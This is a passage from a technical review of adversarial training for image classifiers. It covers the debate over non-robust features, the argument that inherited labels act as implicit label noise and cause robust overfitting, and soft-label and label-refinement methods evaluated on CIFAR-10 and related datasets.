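*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), one of a set of comments on the paper published in the online journal *Distill*, checked whether the perturbations also contained faint traces of robust features. A linear classifier limited to such features reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set after training on the random-target version, but only 6.81% after training on the fixed-target one. Robust features therefore explain part of the random-target result, but they don't explain the fixed-target result.

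*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that the experiment works even without perturbations. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two epochs, had it label all 50,000 training images, and kept the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained only on these unaltered, mislabelled images reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. Wallace calls this a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. A model's mistakes carry information about what it has learned, and a new model trained on them can partly recover it. In another experiment, a digit classifier labelled pictures of clothing, and a new network trained on those labels correctly classified 91.04% of real digits.

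In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept the finding but see it as support for their view. A half-trained model may associate green backgrounds with frogs and call a horse on grass a frog. The label is wrong about the animal, but it still teaches the new model to link green with frogs, which helps on real test images. They add that distillation could not produce an accurate model if the features it passed on were useless.

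Labels can match a model's predictions and still teach almost nothing. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built perturbations that fooled one network while ten others still predicted the original class. These perturbations fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for PGD. When he repeated the fixed-target experiment with them, test accuracy was 2.5%, compared with 23.7% for PGD examples of the same size. A label that matches one model's prediction is therefore informative only if the perturbation also changes features that other models use, as standard PGD perturbations tend to do. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) draws the same distinction and calls examples that don't use such features "adversarial bugs".

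Researchers still disagree about how meaningful non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many are linked to things people can see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues consider them shortcuts that mainly help with one kind of training. They trained networks on images built to contain only robust or only non-robust features, using ordinary labelled training and three methods that learn without labels. In the worst of the four cases on CIFAR-10, non-robust features gave 31% of the accuracy that the same method reached on normal images, and robust features gave 79%.

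### Why useful labels can still harm robustness

The relabelling experiment measures accuracy on clean images. To make a model robust, training should use the original label rather than the attacker's target. If an attack makes the model classify a dog as a frog, adversarial training should teach it to answer "dog" anyway. Labelling the image "frog" trains the model to follow the perturbation.

In a related experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tested the robustness of a model trained on non-robust features. They altered random training images until an ordinary model represented each one internally like a different, labelled image. A new classifier trained on the altered images had 87.68% clean accuracy, which fell to 0.82% under a small attack and 0.0% under one twice as large. A model trained with standard adversarial training and the original labels had 90.83% clean accuracy and 70.90% under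 the larger attack.

Keeping the original label does not always help. Nakkiran points out that the fixed-target result also works in reverse. Suppose someone perturbs every cat towards "deer", does the same for the other classes, and leaves all the labels correct. Ordinary training on these images would link the non-robust features of deer with the label "cat", so the classifier would tend to call real deer cats. He calculates from the CIFAR-10 figures that it would make this kind of error 43.7% of the time. Adversarial training with PGD avoids this problem because it makes new examples against the current model. Once the model starts to rely on a pattern in the perturbations, the next attack can change that pattern.

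## The argument that inherited labels are noisy

An inherited label can be the best single label for an attacked image and still be too confident. Suppose 100 people look at a photograph and all see a cat. After an attack, 90 still see a cat, while the other ten see a dog, a deer or something else. "Cat" is still the right hard label, but it gives that class a probability of 100% when 90% would now be more accurate. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong et al., NeurIPS 2022) argues that this mismatch acts like a set of wrong labels and explains robust overfitting. An earlier version, *Double Descent in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021), gives more of the reasoning.

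### How a correct label can count as noise

The argument compares two distributions over the classes. The true distribution gives the probability that an expert would choose each class for an image. The assigned distribution is the label that training uses.

1. For an unaltered image the two agree, because Dong and colleagues assume that the original dataset contains no label errors.
2. An attack changes the image, and with it the true distribution.
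3. Training copies the old label to the attacked image, so the two distributions now differ.

The evidence for step 2 is indirect. Adversarial examples made against one model often fool others, and people can often see features of other classes in them.

Dong and colleagues measure the mismatch with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

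TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(k) − Q(k)|, summed over all classes k

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no class in common. For the attacked cat, the assigned distribution gives "cat" a probability of 1, while the true distribution gives it 0.9 and spreads the other 0.1 over the remaining classes, so the distance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1.

If 1,000 copies of the attacked image each had a true label drawn from the true distribution, about 900 of those labels would be "cat". Every copy inherits the label "cat", so about 100 inherited labels would be wrong, and these wrong labels are the noise. In general, the distance is the smallest share of labels that can be wrong. Dong and colleagues apply this to a whole dataset. If every attacked image in CIFAR-10 had a true probability of 0.9 for its labelled class, the effect would equal that of wrong labels on about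 10% of the 50,000 training images, or 5,000 images.

None of these images needs a different hard label. Dong and colleagues looked at attacked versions of the most ambiguous images in CIFAR-10 and found that they had become slightly more ambiguous but still matched their labels. They therefore call the mismatch "implicit label noise", to distinguish it from labels that someone has swapped.

Swapped labels harm robustness. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) trained networks on data with some randomly assigned labels. As the share of these labels grew, error under a PGD attack rose sharply, while error on unaltered test images rose much more slowly.

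It is less clear that implicit noise does the same, because two datasets with the same average total variation distance can train a model very differently. In one, every picture is clear but a tenth of the labels are swapped. In the other, every picture looks only 90% like its labelled class. The average distance is 0.1 in both. A model has to memorise 5,000 exceptions to fit the first dataset, but it only has to be more confident than the pictures justify to fit the second. That may also cause overfitting, but results on swapped labels don't show that it does.

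### A lower bound on the noise

Dong and colleagues also derive a minimum for the share of wrong labels. It depends on the data quality q. The quality of one image is the highest probability in its true distribution, so a photograph that everyone calls a cat has a quality of 1, and a blurred one that only 60% call a cat has a quality of 0.6. For a dataset, q is the average over the unaltered images. The bound is:

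share of wrong labels ≥ (ε/2)(1 − q) σ_m/L − (ε²/4) σ_M − √( log(2/η) / 2N )

L is the fastest rate at which the true probability of the labelled class can change as the image changes. σ_m and σ_M are the smallest and largest curvature of that probability near the image, where curvature is how quickly the slope changes. N is the number of images, and η is the chance that an unlucky sample makes the bound fail.

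The proof imagines an ideal classifier that outputs the true distribution, and attacks it with a single step:

1. If the attack lowers the probability of the labelled class by some amount, the total variation distance is at least half that amount. (It is in fact at least the whole amount, because the other classes gain whatever this one loses, so the bound could be stronger.)
2. A step of size ε lowers the probability by about ε times the slope at the image. The slope may flatten along the way, so the proof subtracts a correction for curvature. This gives the second term.
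3. Where the probability is 1, it cannot rise any further, so the slope there is zero. An image with a probability of q must be at least (1 − q)/L away from such a point. If the slope grows by at least σ_m per unit of distance, it has reached at least (1 − q)σ_m/L at the image. This gives the first term.

The first term is larger for bigger budgets and more ambiguous images. The second grows with the square of the budget, so for large enough budgets it outweighs the first and the bound becomes negative, and therefore uninformative. Ignoring the third term, the bound is positive only if ε is below 2(1 − q)σ_m/(Lσ_M). It rises with ε up to half that value and then falls. The third term allows for chance and is only about 0.006 with 50,000 images and η = 0.05.

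For perfectly clear images, q is 1, so the first term disappears and the bound is vacuous. Yet Dong and colleagues assume that most images in the original dataset have a quality close to 1. Their example of 5,000 wrong labels starts from a probability of 1 for the labelled class, so the 10% must be an assumption about what an attack does to a clear picture, since it can't come from the bound.

The curvature condition is also hard to meet. The bound needs σ_m to be above zero, so the probability has to curve upwards in every direction around the image. A single corner pixel with no effect on what people see would make σ_m zero and remove the first term from the bound.

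The condition also conflicts with the proof. The probability of "cat" has a maximum of 1, where its slope is zero. If the probability curved upwards all the way from there to the image, as step 3 needs, it would be higher than 1 at the image. The proof works if the probability instead curves downwards in every direction between the maximum and the image, but then the proof covers only images in the region around the maximum where this holds.

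Real attacks target a trained model, not an ideal classifier. A second version of the bound allows for this by subtracting the gap between the model's output and the true distribution. The guarantee that this gap is small depends on having many training images close together. With ten classes and 95% certainty, the guarantee's main error term drops below 1, the largest possible distance, only if the images form clusters of more than 18 on average. Wider clusters are easier to find, but they increase another error term. The theory therefore suggests how noise might depend on the budget and the data, but it doesn't give the amount of noise for CIFAR-10.

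### Ordinary training on attacked images

Adversarial training makes new examples throughout the run, so the changing attack could itself cause overfitting. To rule this out, Dong and colleagues attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using PGD against an adversarially trained model, and kept the original labels. They then trained a new network on this fixed set for 1,000 epochs with ordinary training, and it still overfitted.

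As a control, they added random Gaussian noise to the images instead. Even noise of 80/255, ten times the usual budget, did not cause the same overfitting. This fits their account, because an attack is designed to push an image of a cat towards another class, such as "dog", and random noise has no such tendency.

The control shows that the size of the change is not what matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the attacked images also contain different patterns from the noisy ones. By Nakkiran's argument, those patterns could mislead a model in ordinary training even if every label were correct. A cleaner test would keep the attacked images and change only their labels.

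### Larger budgets and ambiguous images

If attacks cause label noise by making images more ambiguous, overfitting should increase with the budget, and Dong and colleagues find that it does. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) also finds this on CIFAR-10 for budgets from 2/255 to 8/255, with the mildest overfitting at 2/255. But other explanations predict the same pattern. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to hard images, which a model can fit only by memorising their labels, a problem that worsens as the budget grows.

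Overfitting should also be worse on low-quality images. In a separate study, *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) ranked training images by how often a model correctly classified their attacked versions during training. Removing roughly the lowest-ranked 30% of CIFAR-10 ended robust overfitting under PGD training, and removing about 50% ended it under TRADES. Removing the same number of images at random usually did not end it.

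This is surprising because a smaller training set normally makes overfitting worse. The removed images also contributed little to robustness. With PGD training and early stopping, removing up to 40% of CIFAR-10, lowest quality first, reduced robust accuracy by less than one percentage point.

It is less certain that these images are harmful because their labels are wrong. *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* says that low quality "is not simply label noise". One of the two studies reports that even people cannot easily identify the attacked versions of such images, while the other reports that the attacked versions still match their original labels. Both descriptions come from the researchers' own inspection of examples.

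The definition of quality refers to expert judgement, but no experts rated the images. For the label-noise paper, Dong and colleagues trained ten networks of a common type, ResNet-18, with standard adversarial training. They scored each unaltered image by the average probability that these networks gave to its labelled class. A low score can mean that the image is ambiguous, or that it is clear but unusual and the networks failed to learn it.

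A comparison of network sizes suggests that the second case is common. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trained 60 robust models of each size on CIFAR-10 and counted the training images that all 60 misclassified. There were 5,217 such images for ResNet-18 but only 1,559 for the larger WRN-34-10. An image's ambiguity doesn't depend on the size of the network, so ambiguity alone can't explain the more than 3,600 additional images that all the ResNet-18 models misclassified.

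### Training for 1,000 epochs

In double descent, the test error falls, rises and then falls again. When this happens during one training run, it is called epoch-wise double descent. Rice and colleagues had considered robust overfitting a separate phenomenon because robust test error seemed only to get worse with longer training.

Dong and colleagues trained for 1,000 epochs, several times longer than usual, and found that the robust test error of a large network eventually fell again. On this view, robust overfitting is the middle part of a double descent, and most training runs end before the second descent.

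They take this as further evidence of label noise, because earlier experiments with ordinary training had produced double descent by swapping some labels. The second fall appeared with several network types and with a constant or gradually changing learning rate. It did not appear within 1,000 epochs when they cut the learning rate in steps, perhaps because the rate became too small for the model to change much. Double descent is weaker evidence than the fixed-set test, because label noise is only one of its possible causes.

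### Labels from a model's own predictions

If the inherited label is too confident, a better label would give up some probability to the classes that the attacked image has come to resemble. Dong and colleagues estimate this label with a model. They call the result the rectified model probability, and produce it as follows:

1. Train a model with standard adversarial training. This model is the teacher.
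2. Start training a second model. Attack each image as usual, with the original label steering the attack.
3. Have the teacher predict the class probabilities of the attacked image.
4. Flatten the prediction by dividing the teacher's raw scores by a temperature T. This is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they sum to 1. A T above 1 moves the probabilities closer together.
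5. Multiply the result by λ and add 1 − λ times the hard label.
6. Use this mixture as the training target for the second model.

Only the training target changes. On CIFAR-10, the method chose T = 1.47 and λ = 0.8. With three classes, an attacked picture of a cat might get this label:

| Class | Teacher's prediction | After flattening | After mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (labelled) | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
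| Dog | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Horse | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Mixing in the hard label matters most when the teacher is wrong. If the teacher had given "dog" 0.55 and "cat" 0.35, the flattened values would be 0.49 and 0.36. Mixing would change them to 0.39 for "dog" and 0.49 for "cat", so the labelled class, "cat", would again have the highest value.

Dong and colleagues prove that when the teacher is right about an image, some temperature T brings its prediction at least as close to the true distribution as before. They prove that some λ does the same when the teacher is wrong, provided that the true distribution gives one class at least half the probability. But the settings that suit one image may not suit another, and the method uses a single T and a single λ for the whole dataset.

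To check whether this is reasonable, they built images with a known true distribution by blending each CIFAR-10 picture with one from another class. A blend of 70% cat and 30% dog, for example, has a true distribution of 0.7 and 0.3. The best temperatures for individual images were mostly between 0.5 and 1.5, and the best values of λ between 0.5 and 0.7. Temperatures below 1 sharpen a prediction instead of flattening it, so a T of 1.47 would flatten some predictions that should be sharpened.

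On real data, they choose T and λ by attacking a held-out validation set and minimising the cross-entropy between the mixture and the images' labels. The hard label can't be part of this mixture, because it is also the target, and copying it would always give the lowest cross-entropy. They replace it with the predictions of a model that has overfitted its training labels.

### Results

Dong and colleagues compared three kinds of label on ResNet-18. The fixed settings, T = 2 and λ = 0.5, come from earlier work on learning from a teacher. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. All figures are accuracy under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255. "Best" is the most robust checkpoint of the run and "last" is the final one.

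| Dataset | Label | Best | Last | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Inherited | 47.35% | 41.42% | 5.93 |
| CIFAR-10 | Teacher, fixed settings | 48.76% | 46.33% | 2.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | Teacher, chosen settings | 49.05% | 48.80% | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-100 | Inherited | 24.79% | 19.75% | 5.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | Teacher, fixed settings | 25.77% | 23.58% | 2.19 |
| CIFAR-100 | Teacher, chosen settings | 26.36% | 26.24% | 0.12 |
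| Tiny-ImageNet | Inherited | 17.20% | 15.40% | 1.80 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Teacher, fixed settings | 17.86% | 17.18% | 0.68 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Teacher, chosen settings | 18.29% | 18.39% | −0.10 |

The new labels almost eliminate robust overfitting. Early stopping already avoids most of the damage, so the practical gain is the difference in robust accuracy between the best checkpoints with and without the new labels: 1.70 points on CIFAR-10, 1.57 on CIFAR-100 and 1.09 on Tiny-ImageNet. Clean accuracy at the best checkpoint on CIFAR-10 also rose, from 82.67% to 84.26%. The method requires a second round of adversarial training because the teacher must be trained first.

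The gain carries over to larger networks. On WRN-34-10, the best robust accuracy rose from 52.29% to 54.17%, and the gap shrank from 6.25 to 0.46 points. With TRADES, the best accuracy hardly changed (48.50% against 48.75%), and the gap fell from 2.97 to 0.36 points. TRADES already uses a soft target for the attacked image, so the benefit should be smaller there if the label-noise account is right.

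Other additions can nearly close the gap without a careful choice of T and λ. When the researchers averaged the model's parameters over the later part of training and added a second teacher with ordinary training, the gap with fixed T and λ was 0.09 points on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, the same combination left a gap of 1.42 points, which fell to 0.49 with the chosen T and λ.

### What the new labels measure

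The teacher learned from the inherited labels, so if those labels are noisy, its predictions may repeat their errors. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that a teacher's output can be a poor estimate of the true distribution, especially without careful regularisation. Temperature and mixing improve the estimate only on average over the dataset. The choice of teacher also matters. In Lee and Chung's experiments, a teacher saved at its most robust point reduced the second model's overfitting, while one saved at the end of training increased it.

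The validation step has a similar problem. The attacked validation images keep their original labels, so the method fits T and λ to those labels, even though people may now see a different class.

The labels might also work only because they are softer. For the attacked cat in the example, the fixed settings give the labelled class 0.72 and the chosen ones give it 0.59, so the settings with less overfitting also produce the softer label. In *NoiLin*, Zhang et al. (2022) reduced robust overfitting by deliberately adding wrong labels during training. Random labels contain no information about what an attack has done to a particular image, but over many epochs they average out to a softer label.

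However, Dong and colleagues found that more softening does not always help. When they varied T and λ one at a time, the values chosen by validation loss also gave the best robust accuracy. This match can't show that the new labels are closer to what people see, because both measures count the original label as correct. In *Soften to Defend*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2024) accept the label-noise account and base another way of refining labels on it.

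## Rules for softening the label

Label smoothing softens every label by the same amount. Later methods vary the softness with a model's prediction, the class, the model's confidence in the example or the size of the perturbation. Much of this work starts from the observation that hard labels make adversarially trained models overconfident. *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization* (Zhang, Backes and Zhang, 2023) compares the most robust checkpoint of a CIFAR-10 run with the final one. On attacked training images, the final model mostly predicted the original class, while the more robust checkpoint was less certain.

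### Labels from teachers and averaged models

Dong and colleagues took their rectified labels from one adversarially trained teacher. *Robust Overfitting May Be Mitigated by Properly Learned Smoothening* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) had already used two teachers, one trained adversarially and one trained ordinarily. Its targets mix the hard label with the teachers' predictions, much as rectified labels do.

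Chen and colleagues also averaged the new model's parameters over the course of training. In a comparison by Li and colleagues, this combination ended robust overfitting on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 49.3% at the best checkpoint and 49.4% at the end of training, compared with 47.7% and 40.2% for hard labels. The drawback is having to train both teachers first.

Self-Guided Label Refinement, the method of Li and colleagues, needs no teacher. The model in training supplies its own soft label in three steps:

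1. Mix its predictions for the clean and the attacked image: m = λ f(x) + (1 − λ) f(x + δ).
2. Add the result to a running average of earlier predictions: p ← α p + (1 − α) m.
3. Mix the average with the hard label: q = r p + (1 − r) × hard label.

The running average helps because models grow more confident during training, even in their wrong answers, and including earlier predictions moderates that confidence. On CIFAR-10, the method reached 51.2% accuracy under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint and 50.2% at the end of training. On CIFAR-100, it raised the best result from 22.7% to 27.5%.

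Too much softening reduces accuracy. Raising r from 0.2 to 0.8 lowered robust accuracy from 54.9% to 48.3% and clean accuracy from 83.5% to 69.1%.

A related method, temporal ensembling, keeps the hard label but adds a penalty when a prediction strays from the running average of earlier ones.

Wu, Wang and Chen (2024), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, average the model's parameters instead of its predictions. After each training step, the averaged copy keeps 99.5% of its old parameters and takes 0.5% from the current model. The copy then predicts the class of the clean image, and a temperature flattens this prediction into p. The label is

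q = w p + (1 − w) × hard label, with w = λ − ( p(top class) − p(labelled class) )

and w is set to zero if it would be negative. When the copy is right, the bracket is zero and w equals λ. When it is wrong, w shrinks by the size of the mistake. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the copy gives an image of a cat 0.3 for "cat", 0.5 for "dog" and 0.2 for "horse". Then w is 0.7, and the label becomes 0.51 for "cat", 0.35 for "dog" and 0.14 for "horse". The labelled class always comes out on top as long as λ is below 1.

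The method relies on the copy more as training goes on. On CIFAR-10, λ rises from 0.7 to 0.95 while the temperature falls from 2.5 to 2, so the early labels are close to those from ordinary label smoothing.

The copy labels only the clean image, so every altered version of a photograph gets the same label. Wu and colleagues chose this because robust models give similar predictions for an image before and after an attack. Dong and colleagues, in contrast, based their label-noise argument on the attack changing the correct label. A label based on the clean image can reflect ambiguity in the original photograph, but not ambiguity added by the attack. Wu and colleagues also used the soft label to guide the attack, whereas Dong and colleagues used theirs only as the training target.

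Wu and colleagues want these labels to be well calibrated. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. They found that a robust CIFAR-10 model was less confident when it was wrong, while an ordinary model was often confident even about images from CIFAR-100, most of whose classes it had never seen.

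With a ResNet-18, the labels raised the best AutoAttack accuracy from 48.81% to 50.38% on CIFAR-10 and from 24.95% to 26.87% on CIFAR-100. They reduced robust overfitting but didn't eliminate it. The gap between the best and last checkpoints on CIFAR-10 fell from 5.62 to 3.20 points. The accuracy gain is unlikely to be due to chance, since over five runs average accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack rose from 52.60% to 54.91%, with standard deviations below 0.2 points. The extra prediction added about 2% to training time on this network.

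Other techniques provide part of the same gain. Using the averaged copy as the final model, with hard labels, already gives 49.93% on CIFAR-10, and the soft labels raise this to 50.85%. When training also includes adversarial weight perturbation, which makes small worst-case changes to the model's parameters, the soft labels add 0.46 points on ResNet-18 and 0.25 on the larger WRN-34-10. With TRADES and both techniques, the soft labels lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 51.25% to 50.59%. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the soft target that TRADES already uses.

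### Sharper labels for hard classes

Average robust accuracy can hide large differences between classes, and an attacker who can choose the class would target the weakest one. *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training had 46.44% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, but only 16.8% on its worst class.

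Zhao, Chen and colleagues showed in a simple experiment that the softness of labels affects this imbalance. They first trained a network with smoothing of 0.2 for all classes, then used 0.05 for the hard classes and 0.35 for the easy ones. Accuracy under PGD on the two hardest classes rose from 24.2% and 30.9% to 30.2% and 39.1%, while the average barely changed (52.12% against 52.36%). A sharper label pushes the network towards a more confident prediction, so training concentrates more on that class.

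Their full method, Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation, takes its labels from a robust teacher and gives each class k its own temperature T(k). After each epoch, it compares the new model's loss R(k) on that class with the average loss over all classes:

T(k) ← T(k) − 0.1 × ( R(k) − average R ) / ( largest absolute difference from the average )

All temperatures start at 1. The temperature of the class furthest from the average changes by 0.1 per epoch, and the others change by less. If the teacher gives an image of a cat 0.6 for "cat", 0.3 for "dog" and 0.1 for "horse", a temperature of 0.5 sharpens these to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, while a temperature of 2 flattens them to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Clean and attacked images have separate temperatures because a class can be easy in one form and hard in the other.

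The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. RSLAD is the teacher-based method that Zhao, Chen and colleagues built on, and WAT gives more weight to the worst classes.

| Method | Average over classes | Worst class |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 46.44% | 16.80% |
| TRADES | 48.17% | 25.90% |
| RSLAD | 51.25% | 25.50% |
| WAT | 45.97% | 29.50% |
| Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation | 50.25% | 31.00% |

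Compared with RSLAD, the class temperatures raised accuracy on the worst class by 5.5 points and lowered average accuracy by 1 point. On CIFAR-100, accuracy on the worst tenth of the classes rose from 3.7% to 5.6%, which is still very low, and average accuracy fell from 26.46% to 25.39%.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues sharpen the labels of hard classes, which conflicts with the label-noise account. If hard classes are hard because their images are ambiguous, their labels should be softer, as in difficulty-proportional smoothing. The sharper labels serve to spread training effort across classes, and the better worst-class results are not evidence that these labels describe the images more accurately.

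### Labels that depend on the model's confidence

Confidence also varies within a class. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the label according to whether the model classifies each attacked image correctly. The paper deals with one-step training, which takes little compute but is prone to catastrophic overfitting.

They first sorted each batch into eight groups by confidence and changed the labels of one group at a time. For the least confident images, most of which the model misclassified, they lowered the label's value for the most likely wrong class by 0.1. On average, this raised clean accuracy by 1.18 points and accuracy under PGD by 1.40 points. The same change made training unstable when applied to medium-confidence images, perhaps because images move in and out of that group quickly.

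Their method starts from an ordinary smoothed label, s, and keeps it whenever the model classifies the attacked image correctly. Otherwise the target is

q = s + γ (1 − A) × (hard label) − (1/K) × (likeliest wrong class)

where γ is the share of s that comes from the hard label, A is the model's accuracy on the current batch and K is the number of classes. Suppose the model takes an attacked cat for a dog, with γ = 0.8, A = 0.6 and ten classes. The smoothed label gives 0.82 to "cat" and 0.02 to each other class. The new target gives 1.14 to "cat" and −0.08 to "dog".

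These numbers are no longer probabilities, since one is negative and they add up to 1.22. The negative value makes training directly lower the model's score for "dog". Misclassified images therefore get a stronger correction than a hard label would give, while correctly classified ones keep a soft label.

The method also varies the perturbation budget, from 4/255 for images with the lowest confidence to 12/255 for those with the highest. Large perturbations of low-confidence images had triggered catastrophic overfitting in the earlier experiments. Removing the label adjustment from the full method lowers its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 82.67% to 80.38% and its accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack from 60.44% to 58.21%.

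### Labels that fade with the size of the perturbation

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, make the label softer the further an attack moves the image. The target goes from the hard label at the original image to a uniform label at the edge of the budget:

q = λ × hard label + (1 − λ)/K for every class, with λ = (1 − ‖δ‖/ε)^ρ

The exponent ρ sets how quickly the label approaches uniform as the perturbation grows, and Stutz and colleagues use ρ = 10. For a perturbation half the size of the budget, λ is 0.5 to the power of 10, or about 0.001. With ten classes, the labelled class then gets 0.1009 and each other class gets 0.0999, so the label is almost uniform. With ρ = 1, the labelled class would get 0.55 at the same perturbation size.

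| Perturbation as a share of the budget | λ | Label for the original class | Label for each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5% | 0.599 | 0.639 | 0.040 |
| 10% | 0.349 | 0.414 | 0.065 |
| 25% | 0.056 | 0.151 | 0.094 |
| 50% | 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.100 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

A person shown a cat altered by half the usual budget will normally still see a cat, so this label describes the picture poorly. It is meant to make the model uncertain about any image that an attack has altered. Half of each batch is clean images with hard labels, from which the model learns to be confident about ordinary photographs. In training, the attack searches for the perturbation that gives any wrong class the highest confidence.

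Stutz and colleagues expect this uncertainty to extend beyond the budget, because a uniform prediction makes sense almost anywhere. Standard adversarial training instead requires high confidence up to the edge of the budget, and the model cannot sensibly extend that confidence further out, where there are eventually images of other classes.

They also prove that the rule can resolve conflicting labels. Their example has only two inputs, which have different labels and are exactly ε apart, so an attack can turn each into the other. Standard adversarial training then makes the model misclassify the rarer class, whereas softening the label enough allows it to classify both correctly. The proof has limited practical value on CIFAR-10, where Yang and colleagues found no such conflicts at the usual ε.

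### What rejection does to robust accuracy

At test time, the model of Stutz and colleagues refuses to classify any input for which its highest probability is below a threshold. They set the threshold so that the model keeps 99% of the clean images it classifies correctly. They then redefine robust error:

robust error = (images with an altered version that passes the threshold and gets a wrong class) / (images with any version that passes the threshold)

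Robust accuracy normally measures how often the model gives the right answer under attack, but with rejection it measures how often an attacker fails to get a confident wrong answer. For example, if an attack makes the model label a cat as a dog with 20% confidence, the usual measure counts this as an error. Under the new measure, the model rejects the image and the attack has failed.

Rejecting an input may be enough for a system that can pass difficult cases to a person. It is less useful for a car that has to recognise a stop sign immediately, because an attacker who only wants to prevent an answer can do so by causing a rejection.

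The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10, so lower is better. Both models trained on half clean and half attacked images, with a perturbation budget of 0.03 (slightly under 8/255). Both could reject inputs in every row except the first.

| Test | Hard labels | Fading labels |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images, no rejection | 16.6% | 10.1% |
| Clean images | 15.5% | 6.7% |
| Largest change to any value up to 0.03, as in training | 62.7% | 68.4% |
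| Largest change to any value up to 0.06 | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| Euclidean length of the perturbation up to 2 | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| Sum of all changes up to 24 | 98.4% | 58.8% |
| Number of changes up to 10 | 74.4% | 23.0% |

Fading labels did slightly worse against the attack used in training, but better on clean accuracy and against attacks that measure perturbations differently. On CIFAR-10, the model's uncertainty did not extend to perturbations twice as large. It extended better on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, where the error at that size was 53.1%, compared with 88.4%.

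### Helper examples

*Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-off* (Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2022) recovers clean accuracy by adding images with a different label. Adversarial training teaches the model that every image within the budget of a cat is a cat. The model may extend this region too far and classify real dogs as cats. To prevent this, the method pushes the image beyond the budget in the direction of the attack and has an ordinarily trained model label the result. If that label is "dog", training on it limits how far the new model extends the cat region. The attacked image within the budget keeps its usual target.

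A helper example may still look like a cat to a person, so its label can be wrong in the everyday sense. The label is useful because an ordinary model's answer reflects features that also help on real photographs, which is the reason Ilyas and colleagues gave for their relabelled images.

Wu and colleagues list a ResNet-18 trained with helper examples at 52.60% clean accuracy and 18.14% accuracy under AutoAttack on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 45.87% and 18.06% for their own model with standard adversarial training. Their soft labels, combined with weight averaging, improved clean accuracy less but robustness more, reaching 48.55% and 20.23%.

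*Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (Hameed and Buesser, 2022) uses "helper" for a different kind of image. In each PGD run, the method saves the first image that the model misclassifies, which lies within the budget and close to the decision boundary. The model then trains on this image, with its original label, as well as on the final attacked image. On CIFAR-100, adding these images to temporal ensembling and weight perturbation raised clean accuracy from 56.60% to 62.50% but lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 27.08% to 26.57%. The saved images are closer to clean images than the final attacked ones are, which may explain why they help clean accuracy without a label from another model.

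### Gradient masking

Soft labels discourage extreme predictions and can flatten the loss around each image. The resulting small gradients may stall PGD, so a gain in robust accuracy could come from gradient masking.

Wu and colleagues checked their method for gradient masking. Accuracy under PGD fell to 0% as they increased the perturbation budget, as it should when an attack can change the image freely. Running the attack for more than 16 steps made little difference. The gradients were smaller than with hard labels, but the loss surface was smooth, without the jagged shape typical of masking. The AutoAttack results are stronger evidence, because one of its four attacks uses no gradients. Under AutoAttack, the method gained 1.4 to 1.9 points over standard adversarial training on the three datasets.

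The 2026 method of Zhao, Zhang and colleagues does less well on this test. Under a ten-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 60.44%, compared with 56.36% for TDAT, the earlier one-step method it builds on. Under AutoAttack, the two were nearly equal, at 48.08% and 48.06%. Removing the label adjustment raised accuracy from 49.86% to 50.87% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which compares the labelled class with the closest other class.

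Zhao, Zhang and colleagues explain that sharper boundaries between classes make it harder to push an image towards wrong classes in general but easier to find a path to one particular class. Gradient masking would produce a similar pattern. On either explanation, the label adjustment improved clean accuracy but did not make the model more robust to an attacker who can choose the best attack.

Standard AutoAttack is a poor test for models that reject inputs, because it looks for any wrong answer, even one with low confidence. Stutz and colleagues therefore designed attacks that maximise the confidence of the wrong answer. They used seven attacks with up to 50 random restarts and kept the worst result for each image. On SVHN, the best single run produced an error of 23.6% for the model with fading labels, while all runs together produced 39.1%. For hard labels, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%.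 A single attack would therefore have exaggerated the advantage of fading labels, which was 16.9 points with all runs combined.

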